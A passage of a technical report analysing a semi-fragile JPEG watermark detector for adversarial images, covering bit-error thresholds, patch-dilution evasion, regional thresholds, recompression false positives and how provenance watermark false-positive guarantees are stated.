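$$\text{DR}(s) = 1 - \frac{|A(s)|}{N} \geq \text{DR}(t), \qquad \text{EFNR}(s) = \frac{|A(s) \cap H|}{N} \leq \text{EFNR}(t).$$

Lowering the threshold can raise or lower the harmful share, because both the number of harmful images accepted and the total number accepted can fall. If the detector accepts four images, two of them harmful, and a lower threshold removes the two harmless ones, the harmful share rises from 50% to 100% while the EFNR stays the same.

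This assumes the same attacked images, watermark bits and classifier at every threshold. If the EFNR in a published table rises as the threshold falls, either the table contains a mistake or a new attack was run for each threshold. Likewise, on a fixed set of unattacked images, lowering the threshold can only raise the false positive rate or leave it unchanged.

### Four thresholds for the type 1 CW attack

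Sun and Yang report both rates at four thresholds for this one attack. The table adds the counts, again assuming 1,000 images.

| Threshold | DR | EFNR | Accepted | Accepted and changed | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.4% | 25.3% | 616 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 0.0075 | 54.6% | 16.7% | 454 | 167 | 36.8% |
| 0.005 | 67.5% | 12.3% | 325 | 123 | 37.8% |
| 0.0025 | 85.1% | 5.8% | 149 | 58 | 38.9% |

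Lowering the bit-error threshold from 0.01 to 0.0025 makes the detector reject 467 more images, 195 harmful and 272 harmless. These are 77% of the harmful images it had been accepting and 75% of the harmless ones. The threshold therefore hardly distinguishes harmful images from harmless ones, and the EFNR falls because the detector rejects more of both. Within this range, and for this attack only, the EFNR is roughly 0.4 × (1 − DR).

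The harmful share did not drop steadily, so fainter alterations, which break fewer bits, were not much less harmful. Of the 149 images with a BER of 0.0025 or less, 58 still changed the output.

Subtracting neighbouring rows shows where the harmful images lie.

| BER of the attacked image | Images | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0025 | 149 | 58 | 39% |
| above 0.0025, up to 0.005 | 176 | 65 | 37% |
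| above 0.005, up to 0.0075 | 129 | 44 | 34% |
| above 0.0075, up to 0.01 | 162 | 86 | 53% |
| above 0.01 | 384 | not reported | not reported |

About 53% of the images in the band between 0.0075 and 0.01 were harmful, compared with 37% of those below it. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The first cut, from 0.01 to 0.0075, was therefore the most selective of the three. Below 0.0075 the harmful share shows no clear trend, and the small differences between bands could easily be noise.

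The bands also hold similar numbers of images, between 129 and 176 each. A threshold works best in a gap between two groups, with unattacked images below it and attacked ones above. These attacked images are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 0.01, so any threshold in that range will leave many of them below it.

The threshold has no effect on some attacks. The type 2 attacker's images have no wrong bits, so the detector would accept all of them, including the 15 harmful ones from PGD, even at a threshold of zero.

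### From a rate to a number of bits

A threshold is a rate, but the detector counts bits, and the count depends on the size of the picture. With four watermark bits in each 8×8 block, an image of $W \times H$ pixels holds

$$n = 4 \times \frac{W}{8} \times \frac{H}{8} = \frac{WH}{16}$$

bits, if both sides are multiples of 8. The detector accepts up to $t \times n$ wrong bits, rounded down. A 512×384 image has 3,072 blocks and 12,288 bits, so the four thresholds allow 122, 92, 61 and 30 wrong bits.

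A 64×64 thumbnail has 256 bits, so a threshold of 0.01 allows 2 wrong bits and a threshold of 0.0025 allows none. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4032×3024 pixels has 762,048 bits, so at a threshold of 0.01 the detector would accept it with 7,620 wrong bits.

The same rate is also weaker evidence in a small image. If an attack breaks each bit independently with a probability of 0.012, slightly above the threshold of 0.01, it breaks about 147 bits on average in the 512×384 image. The detector accepts that image only if 122 or fewer bits break, which happens about 2% of the time. In the thumbnail, the attack breaks about 3 bits on average, and the detector accepts the image about 40% of the time. The number of broken bits probably varies more than this in practice, because damage to a block's reference coefficient can invert all four of its bits at once.

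ImageNet photographs vary in size, which may explain some of the variation in BER among the 1,000 test pictures. Anyone using the detector on much smaller pictures would have to measure the rates again, even with the same threshold.

### A small patch in a large picture

Since the BER is an average over the whole image, it dilutes any change that an attacker confines to one part. If the attacker alters a fraction $f$ of the blocks and a fraction $e$ of the bits in those blocks comes back wrong, then, with no errors elsewhere,

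$$\text{BER} = f \times e.$$

For overwritten blocks, $e$ is about 0.5, so the BER exceeds 0.01 only when $f$ exceeds 0.02. An attacker can therefore replace about 2% of the picture before the detector is likely to flag it, or about 0.5% if the threshold is 0.0025.

The value of one half has some support from other watermarks. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026), a benchmark of watermarks that cover part of an image, found that painting over the marked region or pasting something onto it drove bit recovery towards random guessing. In *TAG-WM*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) hide a watermark in an image generator's starting noise. They also assume an error rate of 0.5 in altered areas, and measured 0.145 in unaltered ones.

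In the 512×384 image, 2% is 61 blocks, a patch of roughly 62×62 pixels. Such a patch breaks 122 bits on average, exactly the limit, so it passes about half the time. An attacker who limits the patch to 53 blocks breaks about 106 bits and passes about 99% of the time. In the 12-megapixel photograph, 2% is a patch of about 490×490 pixels, large enough to cover a face or a distant road sign.

If the attacker changes the blocks less, so that only a tenth of their bits are wrong, the patch can cover 10% of the image before the BER reaches 0.01.

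All three attacks that Sun and Yang report could alter the whole image, so their results don't show how often replacing a patch of 2% would fool the classifier. That depends on what the patch covers. Replacing 2% of the sky would probably do nothing, but replacing a road sign would change which sign the classifier has to identify.

### Thresholds for parts of an image

A detector could instead compute the BER separately for each region and reject the image if any region has too many errors. The 512×384 image divides into 48 regions of 64×64 pixels, each with 256 bits. Suppose the detector rejects an image when more than 10% of the bits in any region are wrong. This rate is ten times the whole-image threshold of 0.01, but 26 wrong bits in one region are enough to exceed it, and an attacker would produce that many by overwriting about 13 blocks. Exceeding the whole-image threshold takes about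 62 overwritten blocks.

If the regions form a fixed grid, an attacker could centre the patch on a corner where four of them meet. A patch that overwrites 12 blocks in each region, 48 in total, often goes undetected. Overlapping regions would prevent most of these misses. The detector would also have to keep its whole-image threshold, because an attack that breaks 2% of the bits everywhere would rarely break 10% in any one region.

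More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of the 48 regions has a 0.1% chance of failing in a harmless image, and the regions fail independently, then 4.7% of harmless images will have at least one failure. Keeping the share of harmless images with a failure at 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per region.

*Where is the Watermark?* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2025) locates tampering by dividing an image into blocks and testing each for the watermark at a 5% significance level. In unedited watermarked images, between 5% and 8% of the area failed the test, depending on the dataset. A rule that rejected an image for a single failed block would therefore reject most unedited images that are divided into a few dozen blocks.

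In Bulychev and colleagues' example, the failed blocks in an unedited image were scattered, while pasting two people into the same image produced one large cluster of failures. A detector could use this difference by requiring several neighbouring blocks to fail. The researchers apply a simple version of this rule when they draw their maps, recolouring any block whose neighbours all differ from it. To judge the whole image, however, they only count the blocks that pass and compare the total with a threshold, which brings the dilution back.

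Their results also show that theoretical error rates can be too low. A test at the 5% level should detect a watermark in about 5% of the area of an unwatermarked image, but they detected one in 17% to 19%. Plain areas of similar colour, such as a dark shadow, can pass or fail together, which breaks the assumption that they are independent. Regional thresholds for Sun and Yang's detector would need checking on real pictures for the same reason.

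Chen and colleagues look for areas where wrong bits are dense instead of using a fixed grid. One version of their method slides windows of several sizes over the map of errors, and another trains a small neural network to find the areas. They scored both by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. For logos pasted into images, the windows scored 0.56 and the network 0.91. Simple windows evidently find such changes but outline them poorly, which matters less when a detector only has to accept or reject an image. When they compared their method with an earlier one on unfamiliar editing tools, the edits covered between 30% and 70% of the image, so those results don't show how well their method finds a patch covering 2%.

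In *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection*, Hosseini and Mahdavi (2021) classify images by their pattern of bit errors instead of using a single threshold. They hide three copies of each bit in a 4×4 block, build error maps by voting among the copies, and compute seven features to sort images into four classes: untouched, unintentionally changed, tampered with, or both unintentionally changed and tampered with. They report 97.97% accuracy. This approach seems promising for detecting adversarial examples, because compression and a pasted patch can produce the same BER but very different error maps. However, the reported accuracy applies only to the kinds of tampering they tested, and an adversarial change spread thinly across the image may look more like compression than a pasted patch.

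The order of the tests also matters. *All in One* (Wu, Wang and Guo, 2026) protects portraits by hiding the original positions of 68 facial landmarks in the image, then comparing them with the landmarks in the received image. It first checks the average distance over the whole face, and checks separate features such as the eyes only if the whole face fails. This limits false alarms, but a change too small to fail the whole-face check never reaches the regional one, so detecting local attacks requires running the regional check on every image.

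Benign processing can also damage local tests. *Semi-fragile Tamper Detection and Recovery based on Region Categorization* (2018) describes a tamper-locating watermark that is reliable only at JPEG quality factors of 85 to 100, while Sun and Yang's system permits quality factors down to 50. In *What Breaks Local Watermarks?*, localisation suffered most from transformations that shifted the picture out of alignment. Regional thresholds look worth testing for this detector, but these results don't show that they would stop an adversarial patch without rejecting too many harmless pictures.

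### Why the published curve is a best case

The row for 0.01 exactly matches Sun and Yang's main result for type 1 CW, and they describe no new attack for the other thresholds, so all four rows are almost certainly based on the same images. The attacker made those images without trying to keep the BER below any particular value.

An attacked 512×384 image with 40 wrong bits passes easily at a threshold of 0.01 but fails at 0.0025, where the limit is 30 wrong bits. In the table, this would count as a stopped attack. An attacker who knew about the stricter limit might have found a slightly different alteration that still changed the label but produced only 28 wrong bits.

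The nesting argument survives in a weaker form when attackers respond. Let $E(a, t)$ be the EFNR of attack $a$ at threshold $t$, and let

$$E^*(t) = \max_a E(a, t)$$

be the EFNR of the best attack available. For every attack, $E(a, s) \leq E(a, t)$ when $s < t$, so $E^*(s) \leq E^*(t)$ too. A lower threshold never helps the attacker. It may not hurt much either, because the attacker can switch to whatever works best at the new setting.

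Each EFNR in the table is therefore a lower bound on $E^*$ at that threshold. At 0.0025, the best attack succeeds at least 5.8% of the time on these pictures, and the tests don't establish an upper limit. The fall from 25.3% to 5.8% is the benefit against an attacker who doesn't adjust. If the attacker does adjust, the benefit could be anything from just as large to almost nothing.

### Reporting a threshold study

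The four published thresholds show that the setting matters a great deal, but the same attacks could have produced a complete curve. For each image, the tester needs to record only the number of watermark bits, how many came back wrong, and whether the output changed after the detector's rounding. Sorting the images by BER then gives the DR and the EFNR at every possible threshold, including zero. If the tester publishes the list, readers can calculate the rates at any threshold they choose.

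The output has to come from a run that accepts every image. Otherwise the list doesn't show harm among images above the original threshold, such as the 384 in the last band. If the list included those results, the curve could continue above 0.01, where an owner who needs to permit more processing might want to set the threshold.

Next to the curve, a study should plot the distribution of BER per image for unattacked images, harmless attacked images and harmful attacked images, because sets with the same average BER can have different detection rates. If a set of attacked images has an average BER of 0.008, every image might be at 0.008, and a threshold of 0.01 would catch none of them. Or four fifths might have no errors and the rest a BER of 0.04, and the same threshold would catch one in five. The study should plot the unattacked images separately for each kind of processing that the system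 permits.

Wu and colleagues do much of this for their facial landmarks. They plot the distances after ordinary distortions alongside those after deepfake manipulation, and use validation images to find the threshold where the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by the widest margin, which is 3.2375 pixels. This rule gives equal weight to the rates of missed attacks and false alarms, which would suit few owners of a safety system, but readers can at least see how they chose the threshold.

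The threshold should be chosen on images not used in the final test. Sun and Yang don't mention using a separate set to choose theirs. With one setting and 1,000 images, the resulting bias is probably small. It would grow if someone tuned regional thresholds, window sizes and a clustering rule on the same images, because more settings allow a closer fit to those particular images. It is cleaner to split the images first, choose every setting on one part, and then attack and score the other part once. An owner who switched to 0.0025 after seeing the published table should treat 5.8% as an estimate to confirm on new images, with a new attack aimed at the new threshold.

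## Testing benign processing and choosing the threshold

A lower bit-error threshold stops more attacks, but it also makes the detector reject more images that have only been through ordinary processing. An owner choosing a threshold needs to know how many more, but the published figures are consistent with a wide range of answers.

### Surviving some changes and breaking under others

Watermarks differ in how much they withstand. A fragile watermark breaks at almost any change, so it can show only that nobody has touched the image. A robust watermark should survive nearly everything, including attempts to remove it, because it carries a message such as the owner's name. A semi-fragile watermark, like Sun and Yang's, should break only under changes that the system doesn't permit.

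A watermark can be too robust to detect attacks. In *OF-SemWat*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2025) hide a text description of a picture in the picture itself. When they replaced 25% of a watermarked picture with unwatermarked material, they still recovered the text without any bit errors. This suits their purpose of comparing the text with a picture that someone may have altered, but a detector that counted bit errors would have accepted the altered picture.

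Tondi and colleagues also tested EditGuard, an earlier system that uses a semi-fragile watermark to locate tampering. After an AI tool repainted 5% to 20% of a picture, EditGuard located the change with 96% to 99% accuracy. After JPEG compression at quality factor 70, a 10% crop or a 5° rotation, its accuracy was zero, because it marked the whole picture as tampered. Tondi and colleagues attribute this to EditGuard being robust only to the kinds of processing used in training.

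Whether a watermark counts as semi-fragile therefore depends on which changes the system's owner decides to permit. Sun and Yang permit only JPEG recompression at a quality factor of 50 or above. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) has a longer list of "permissible distortions": JPEG at quality 60, random noise, blur and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Rejecting a blurred picture would be a false positive only under the second policy.

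### Repeated JPEG compression

Sun and Yang recompressed watermarked, unattacked images up to five times, choosing a random quality factor from 50 to just under 100 for each round.

| Rounds of recompression | Average BER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00067 |
| 2 | 0.0082 |
| 3 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.038 |

The average after two rounds is about twelve times the average after one, and the rounding in the method helps to explain the jump. The encoder first moves each carrying coefficient to a multiple of its quality-50 step, the centre of the range that the detector reads as one integer. Every save after that can shift the coefficient by up to half the step size it uses. If the image's own step is $Q_{ori}$ and the later saves use steps $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the coefficient ends up at most

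$$\frac{Q_{ori} + q_1 + \dots + q_n}{2}$$

from the centre. The detector reads the right integer if this distance is less than $Q_{50}/2$, so it can misread a carrier only when the steps add up to at least the quality-50 step.

On the usual JPEG scale, a step at quality factor $QF$ is about $2 - QF/50$ times the quality-50 step, for any $QF$ from 50 to 100. After one round, the carriers are therefore safe if the original and new quality factors add up to more than 150, as 95 and 60 do. After two rounds, the three quality factors must add up to more than 250. Sun and Yang's random quality factors average about 75, so two rounds often use up the margin. (These sums ignore small errors from rounding pixel values and step sizes.)

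In the earlier worked example, the encoder set the coefficient to 64, and the image's own step of 10 changed it to 60. The quality-50 step is 16, so the detector should read 4.

| Step used to recompress | Integer stored | Value restored | Value ÷ 16 | Integer read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 3.75 | 4 | correct |
| 11 | 5 | 55 | 3.44 | 3 | bit error |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 4.00 | 4 | correct |

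Recompressing at quality 50, the lowest permitted quality, uses the coarsest steps but does no harm, because the detector uses the same steps and the coefficient moves back to the centre. A tester who tried only this quality, expecting it to be the hardest case, might find no errors and miss those caused by a step of 11, which corresponds to a quality factor of about 66.

### What the averages leave open

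Sun and Yang define a recompression false positive rate as the share of watermarked, unattacked, recompressed images that the detector rejects. Their workshop paper reports only average BERs, which don't determine this rate. For example, the average BER of 0.00067 after one round could come from every image having that BER, and the detector would then reject none of them at either threshold. The same average could also come from about one image in 15 having a BER just above 0.01 and the rest having no errors, and the detector would then reject about one in 15 at both thresholds.

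Markov's inequality sets an upper limit. If $B$ is the BER of a randomly chosen image, every rejected image contributes more than $t$ to the average, so

$$P(B > t) \leq \frac{E[B]}{t}.$$

There is also a lower limit when the average exceeds the threshold. Accepted images have a BER of at most $t$ and rejected ones a BER of at most 1, so

$$P(B > t) \geq \frac{E[B] - t}{1 - t}.$$

The published averages therefore allow the following rejection rates:

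| Rounds | Rejected at threshold 0.01 | Rejected at threshold 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 6.7% | 0% to 26.8% |
| 2 | 0% to 82% | 0.6% to 100% |
| 3 | 1.1% to 100% | 1.9% to 100% |
| 5 | 2.8% to 100% | 3.6% to 100% |

For two rounds at 0.0025, Markov's bound comes to 328%, which sets no limit at all.

Sun and Yang call the watermark "very robust" to one or two rounds at a threshold of 0.01, but to only one round at 0.0025. The average BER fits both claims, since it is 0.00067 after one round, which is below both thresholds, and 0.0082 after two, which is below only 0.01. But the detector judges each image separately, and with an average of 0.0082, even a modest spread would push many images above 0.01. I would therefore not rely on the two-round claim without the actual rejection rate. The one-round claim is more plausible, although the average alone would allow the stricter detector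 to reject more than a quarter of the images.

### Why wrong bits come in clusters

The range between these limits depends on how the errors cluster. If they didn't cluster at all, and each of the 12,288 bits of a 512×384 image flipped independently at the average rate, about 8 bits would be wrong after one round. The detector would almost never reject the image, even at a threshold of 0.0025, which allows 30 wrong bits. After two rounds, about 101 bits would be wrong, and the detector would reject about 1.5% of images at 0.01 and practically all of them at 0.0025.

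Sun and Yang didn't measure whether bit errors cluster, but their method gives reason to expect it, because one changed reference bit can invert all four bits of its block. Eight blocks inverted this way produce 32 wrong bits, enough for the detector to reject the 512×384 image at a bit-error threshold of 0.0025.

The reference coefficient may be more vulnerable than the carriers because, as the paper describes it, the encoder centres the carriers but leaves the reference where it was, possibly close to a boundary between two integers. However, if recompression flipped the reference bit in 1% of blocks, the average BER after one round would be about 0.01, fifteen times the measured value. Either such flips are very rare or Sun and Yang's program also centres the reference, which the paper doesn't mention.

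Errors probably cluster by image too, since a picture saved at high quality and recompressed gently should have almost none. Choi, Won and colleagues (2025), in *README*, found such clustering in a different watermark, which hides 64 bits in each patch of a picture. They compressed 1,000 pictures at quality 50 and reported both the average BER and the share of pictures with no wrong bits. The last column gives the share expected if errors were independent.

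| Bits per picture | Average BER | Pictures with no wrong bits | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.31% | 86.6% | 82% |
| 512 | 0.52% | 37.3% | 7% |
| 2,048 | 0.67% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |

The same tests show that a lower average BER can come with fewer error-free pictures. Choi and colleagues added a small network to correct wrong bits and trained it in several ways. Training on the exact errors gave an average BER of 0.11% and left 83.7% of pictures free of errors. Training on random errors gave a higher average BER, 0.14%, but left 86.3% of pictures free of errors. They suggest that the network trained on the exact errors had overfitted to rare pictures with many errors.

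### Measuring each permitted operation

To test benign processing, the tester should first write down the permitted operations and their exact settings. The tester then applies each operation separately to watermarked, unattacked pictures and records every picture's BER. An average over all operations could hide one that fails badly.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives a short example of such a list: JPEG compression at quality 80, a 10% crop enlarged back to the original size, and a simulated screenshot, which shrinks the picture to 75%, saves it at quality 70 and enlarges it again. The researchers applied each operation separately to 500 pictures.

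For Sun and Yang's detector, the list might look like this. The last column is a prediction from the method.

| Operation | Settings to test | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recompression | every quality factor from 50 to 99, one to five rounds, several programs | few errors after one round, many more after several |
| Resizing | slight and large reductions and enlargements | about half the bits wrong, because the 8×8 blocks no longer line up |
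| Cropping | a few pixels, a whole block, 10% of the picture | about half the bits wrong, unless the detector can work out where each block was |
| Format change | PNG, WebP and any other format in use | few errors with PNG, which keeps the pixel values; lossy formats need testing like recompression |

Sun and Yang permit only the first of these, so by their definition rejecting a resized picture is not a false positive. An owner whose software resizes pictures before they reach the detector would count it as one. That owner could add the watermark after resizing, or run the detector before the resizing step.

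Measurements on other watermarks suggest that resizing and cropping deserve particular attention. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) tested watermarks that store each bit in its own square of the picture and were not trained to withstand processing. The table compares their 64-bit version with the two watermarks that Tondi and colleagues tested.

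| Watermark | BER after JPEG | BER after cropping | BER after resizing to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistroń and Piotrowski, 64 bits | 39.2% (quality 50) | 18.3% (80% of area kept) | 47.5% |
| EditGuard's robust 64-bit mark, in Tondi and colleagues | 16.1% (quality 70) | 49.2% (10% crop) | 68.5% |
| OF-SemWat, 1,000 bits | 0% (quality 70) | 0% (10% crop) | 0% |

OF-SemWat performs so well partly because it spreads each bit over many coefficients. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's tests, the same crop broke 18.3% of bits in 32-pixel squares and 46.1% in 8-pixel squares, the size of a JPEG block. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), whose watermark uses 8×8 DCT blocks, reports that the watermark survives JPEG compression and cropping but that resizing is the main threat because it misaligns the blocks.

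How mild an operation looks is a poor predictor of its BER. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pixels by almost the same amount, with PSNRs of about 12.2 dB, but the BER was 0.01% for halving the brightness and 49.3% for cropping. Across 31 operations, the size of the change was practically unrelated to the BER.

They also warn that "JPEG quality 50" damages images by different amounts depending on the program and the picture. Recording the actual step sizes would be sensible for Sun and Yang's detector, since those determine whether a carrier can break. Averages over a range of settings are less useful. In *Enhancing Robustness in Post-Processing Watermarking*, Huang, Yeo and colleagues (2025) report that 68% to 93% of bits were read correctly after compression, depending on how they trained the watermark, but each figure averages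 results for quality factors from 90 down to 10, so a reader can't extract the result for quality 50.

Permitted operations also occur in sequence. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks after AI editing alone and after editing followed by each of seven distortions. After editing alone, only one watermark clearly differed from the rest, but the added distortions exposed differences among the others. A picture that passes after one operation may have little margin left for the next, so the test should include the sequences that pictures go through in practice.

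A threshold chosen to give a certain error rate needs checking on pictures that were not used to set it. Lee and Cho aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of unwatermarked pictures would be mistaken for watermarked ones. They set thresholds on part of a 500-picture set and checked them on the rest, where the average rate was between 0.8% and 1.2%, depending on the method.

### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

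With these rates, the owner can compare thresholds by what their mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the share of incoming images that someone has attacked, $c_m$ the cost of a harmful attack that the detector misses, and $c_r$ the cost of rejecting a benign image. The expected cost per image at threshold $t$ is

$$p \, c_m \, \text{EFNR}(t) + (1-p) \, c_r \, \text{FPR}(t).$$

The FPR here covers the system's usual mix of benign images, so each operation's rejection rate counts in proportion to how often the operation occurs. Lowering the threshold from $t$ to $s$ reduces the expected cost if

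$$\text{FPR}(s) - \text{FPR}(t) < \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c_m}{c_r} \times \big(\text{EFNR}(t) - \text{EFNR}(s)\big).$$

In words, the rise in benign rejections must be smaller than the attack odds times the cost ratio times the fall in EFNR.

For type 1 CW, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0025 reduces the EFNR from 25.3% to 5.8%, a fall of 19.5 percentage points. If one image in 1,000 is attacked and a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless rejection, the rarity of attacks and their greater harm roughly cancel out. The lower threshold is then better if benign rejections rise by less than about 19.5 points. If a missed attack is only 100 times as harmful, the limit drops to about 2 points. Making attacks ten times rarer would lower the limit by the same factor.

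Markov's bounds can sometimes decide between thresholds without further tests. Suppose 90% of benign images arrive as the encoder left them, 9% have been recompressed once and 1% twice, and the detector accepts all the untouched ones, as Sun and Yang claim it does. At worst, lowering the threshold to 0.0025 adds 26.8% of the images recompressed once and all of those recompressed twice to the rejections, or 3.4% of benign images. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the limit on this increase is 19.5 points, so the lower threshold is worth using. At a ratio of 100, the limit is 2 points and the true increase could be above or below it, so the owner has to measure the rate.

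It also helps to check each step separately, because a large reduction in the threshold can be worthwhile overall even if its last step isn't. The table keeps the cost ratio of 1,000 and uses invented increases in benign rejections.

| Change of threshold | Fall in EFNR, and largest rise worth accepting | Invented rise in benign rejections | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.0075 | 8.6 points | 1 point | yes |
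| 0.0075 to 0.005 | 4.4 points | 2 points | yes |
| 0.005 to 0.0025 | 6.5 points | 10 points | no |

The owner would do better to stop at 0.005, even though comparing only the first and last thresholds would favour 0.0025. The whole reduction adds 13 points of rejections, which is less than the 19.5 allowed.

The fall in EFNR is the least certain number in the rule because attackers may adjust to the lower threshold. If the real fall were only 5 points, the limit at a cost ratio of 1,000 would also shrink to 5 points. The cost of a rejection may also vary. A factory camera can easily retake one picture, but if a software update adds a second round of compression to every picture, the detector may reject most of them and stop the production line.

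### How many rejected images are attacks

Even a detector with good rates mostly raises false alarms when attacks are rare. Take the DR of 85.1% at a threshold of 0.0025, and assume an FPR of 1% and one attack per 1,000 images. Out of a million images, 1,000 are attacked and the detector rejects 851 of them. It also rejects 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. The share of rejected images that are attacks is

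$$\frac{851}{851 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%.$$

For half of the rejected images to be attacks, the FPR would have to be about 0.085%.

Taking another picture is a reasonable response to a rejection, but shutting down the camera as compromised would be wrong about 92% of the time. The lower threshold can still be worth its false alarms, because it stops 195 more harmful images per 1,000 attacks than a threshold of 0.01 does. Even if it caused all 9,990 false rejections, it would be the better choice as long as a missed attack did more than about 51 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

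## Stating a false-positive guarantee

Sun and Yang claim a "guaranteed zero false positive rate" in their abstract. The claim is correct under their definition, which covers only watermarked images that nobody has since attacked or processed. The guarantee doesn't cover recompressed images, although their framework also treats those as benign and counts rejecting one as a false positive. Someone reading only the abstract could easily expect the detector never to reject a harmless image.

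A claim about false positives can rest on a proof, a probability model of the bits, or a count of errors in a test. These cover different images and make different assumptions, so readers can't tell much from the claim unless they know which one supports it.

### Why an untouched watermark has no wrong bits

The zero comes from a lemma about rounding a number twice, which Sun and Yang take from Ching-Yung Lin and Shih-Fu Chang's 2000 work on JPEG authentication. Let $q_0$ be a quantisation step, let $d = kq_0$ for some integer $k$, and let $q$ be any smaller step. If you round $d$ to the nearest multiple of $q$, divide the result by $q_0$ and round to the nearest integer, you get $k$ back.

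To prove this, let $d'$ be the value after the first rounding:

$$d' = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{d}{q}\right) q.$$

Rounding to the nearest multiple of $q$ moves a number by at most half of $q$, so

$$|d - d'| \leq \frac{q}{2}.$$

Dividing by $q_0$ and using $q < q_0$ gives

$$\left| k - \frac{d'}{q_0} \right| \leq \frac{q}{2q_0} < \frac{1}{2}.$$

The integer $k$ is therefore less than one half away from $d'/q_0$, which makes it the nearest integer, and the second rounding returns it.

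In the watermark, $q_0$ is the quality-50 step, $d$ is a coefficient just after the encoder has written a bit into it, and $q$ is the step in the image's own table. In the earlier worked example, a coefficient of 64 became 60 when the encoder saved it with a step of 10, and the detector still read 4. By the lemma, any other step below 16 would have given the same reading.

The lemma covers the four carriers in each block but not the reference coefficient, which the encoder leaves unchanged and which is usually not a multiple of the quality-50 step. The original image is already a JPEG file, and the watermarked file stores the same integer for this coefficient with the same step, so the encoder and the detector still calculate the reference bit from the same number. The detector therefore reads all five coefficients correctly in every block. The bit error rate (BER) is then exactly zero, and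 the detector accepts the image at any threshold, including zero.

The argument about the reference can fail if a camera embeds the watermark as it takes the picture, one of the uses Sun and Yang suggest. Suppose the camera's encoder reads a reference coefficient of 55 before saving the picture. With a quality-50 step of 16, this gives the integer 3, or 011 in binary. Saving with a step of 12 then changes 55 to 60, which the detector reads as 4, or 100. The second-last and third-last digits have both changed, so all four watermark bits in the block come back wrong whichever digit the switch bit selects. The camera can avoid this by quantising the picture with its own table before reading the reference.

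### Images the proof doesn't cover

The proof requires the image's own steps to be smaller than those of quality factor 50, though equal steps are also safe because the coefficient is then already a multiple of the step. A file saved at quality 40, for example, typically has a step of 13 where quality 50 has a step of 10. If the encoder sets a coefficient with that step to 20, the file stores the integer 2 and restores it as 26, and the detector reads 3 instead of 2.

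The guarantee also requires the detector to work from the coefficients stored in the file. If another program opens the picture and passes on pixels rounded to whole numbers, the coefficients shift slightly. A carrier can move by a further $(q_0 - q)/2$ before the detector misreads it. This margin is 3 for steps of 16 and 10, but only 0.5 for steps of 16 and 15. Pixel rounding typically shifts a coefficient by about 0.3, so errors would be rare, but the proof no longer rules them out. Very bright or dark blocks are at more risk because the program also clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255.

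Saving the image again as a JPEG uses up the same margin. The earlier rounding sums for repeated compression prove that the carriers are safe after one extra save if the two quality factors add up to more than 150, but this result also doesn't cover the reference coefficient. For all other recompressed images, the owner has to measure the rate.

An encoder can check most of this by comparing the image's table with the quality-50 table, then saving the file, reading the bits back with the detector's own program and holding back any image that has an error. This would also catch programming mistakes, which a lemma about rounding can't rule out.

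The proof does not cover images that never had a watermark, but the detector rejects practically all of them. If the encoder picks the secret watermark bits with fair coin flips, an unmarked 512×384 image passes at a threshold of 0.01 with probability below $10^{-3400}$.

Sun and Yang don't count these rejections as false positives, because their rate covers only watermarked images, but the owner may. If 2% of a factory's pictures come from an older camera without an encoder, the detector will reject that 2% even when nobody attacks, and its guaranteed false-positive rate will still be zero.

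### A false positive means something else for provenance watermarks

Papers on provenance watermarks, which record where an image came from, often give false positive rates as low as one in a million. These figures don't apply to a detector like Sun and Yang's, because "positive" has the opposite meaning for that detector.

| | Tamper detector, such as Sun and Yang's | Provenance detector |
|---|---|---|
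| Positive result | the image is rejected as attacked | the image is declared watermarked |
| False positive | an unattacked watermarked image with too many wrong bits | an unmarked image with too many matching bits |
| Unmarked image that passes as marked | a wrong acceptance | a false positive |

For a provenance detector, the usual guarantee treats the bits read from an unmarked image as $n$ independent tosses of a fair coin. If the detector declares a watermark when at least $m$ bits match, the false positive rate is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

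$$P(X \geq m) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \binom{n}{i} 2^{-n}.$$

Lee and Cho use this formula for Gaussian Shading, one of the eight watermarks in their 2026 benchmark. The watermark has 256 bits, and the detector declares it present if 147 or more match. An unmarked image should match on 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 147 is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The nominal false positive rate is 1%, but the rule as implemented has a tail probability of 1.0285%.

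The false-positive rate slightly exceeds the 1% target because the program also accepts a count of exactly 147 matches. Requiring more than 147 would lower the rate to 0.73%. This hardly matters with 256 bits, but with 16 bits, requiring at least 13 matches gives 1.06% and requiring more than 13 gives 0.21%, a fivefold difference. A guarantee should therefore state whether a match count equal to the threshold is accepted.

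Sun and Yang's detector also reads 256 bits, from a 64×64 thumbnail, but requires at least 254 to be correct. The threshold can be that strict because every genuine image should arrive almost intact. A provenance detector has to recognise its mark after heavy editing, so it accepts a far weaker match and does more to limit chance matches.

### When the bits aren't independent coin tosses

Lee and Cho describe the 1.0285% as a reference value from a model, not a measured rate. The model assumes that the bits are fair and independent, and small departures from either assumption have large effects.

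If each bit of an unmarked image matched with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5, the false positive rate would rise from about 1% to 4.7%. Correlation can do more damage. If every pair of bits has correlation $\rho$, the number of matches has variance

$$\frac{n}{4}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

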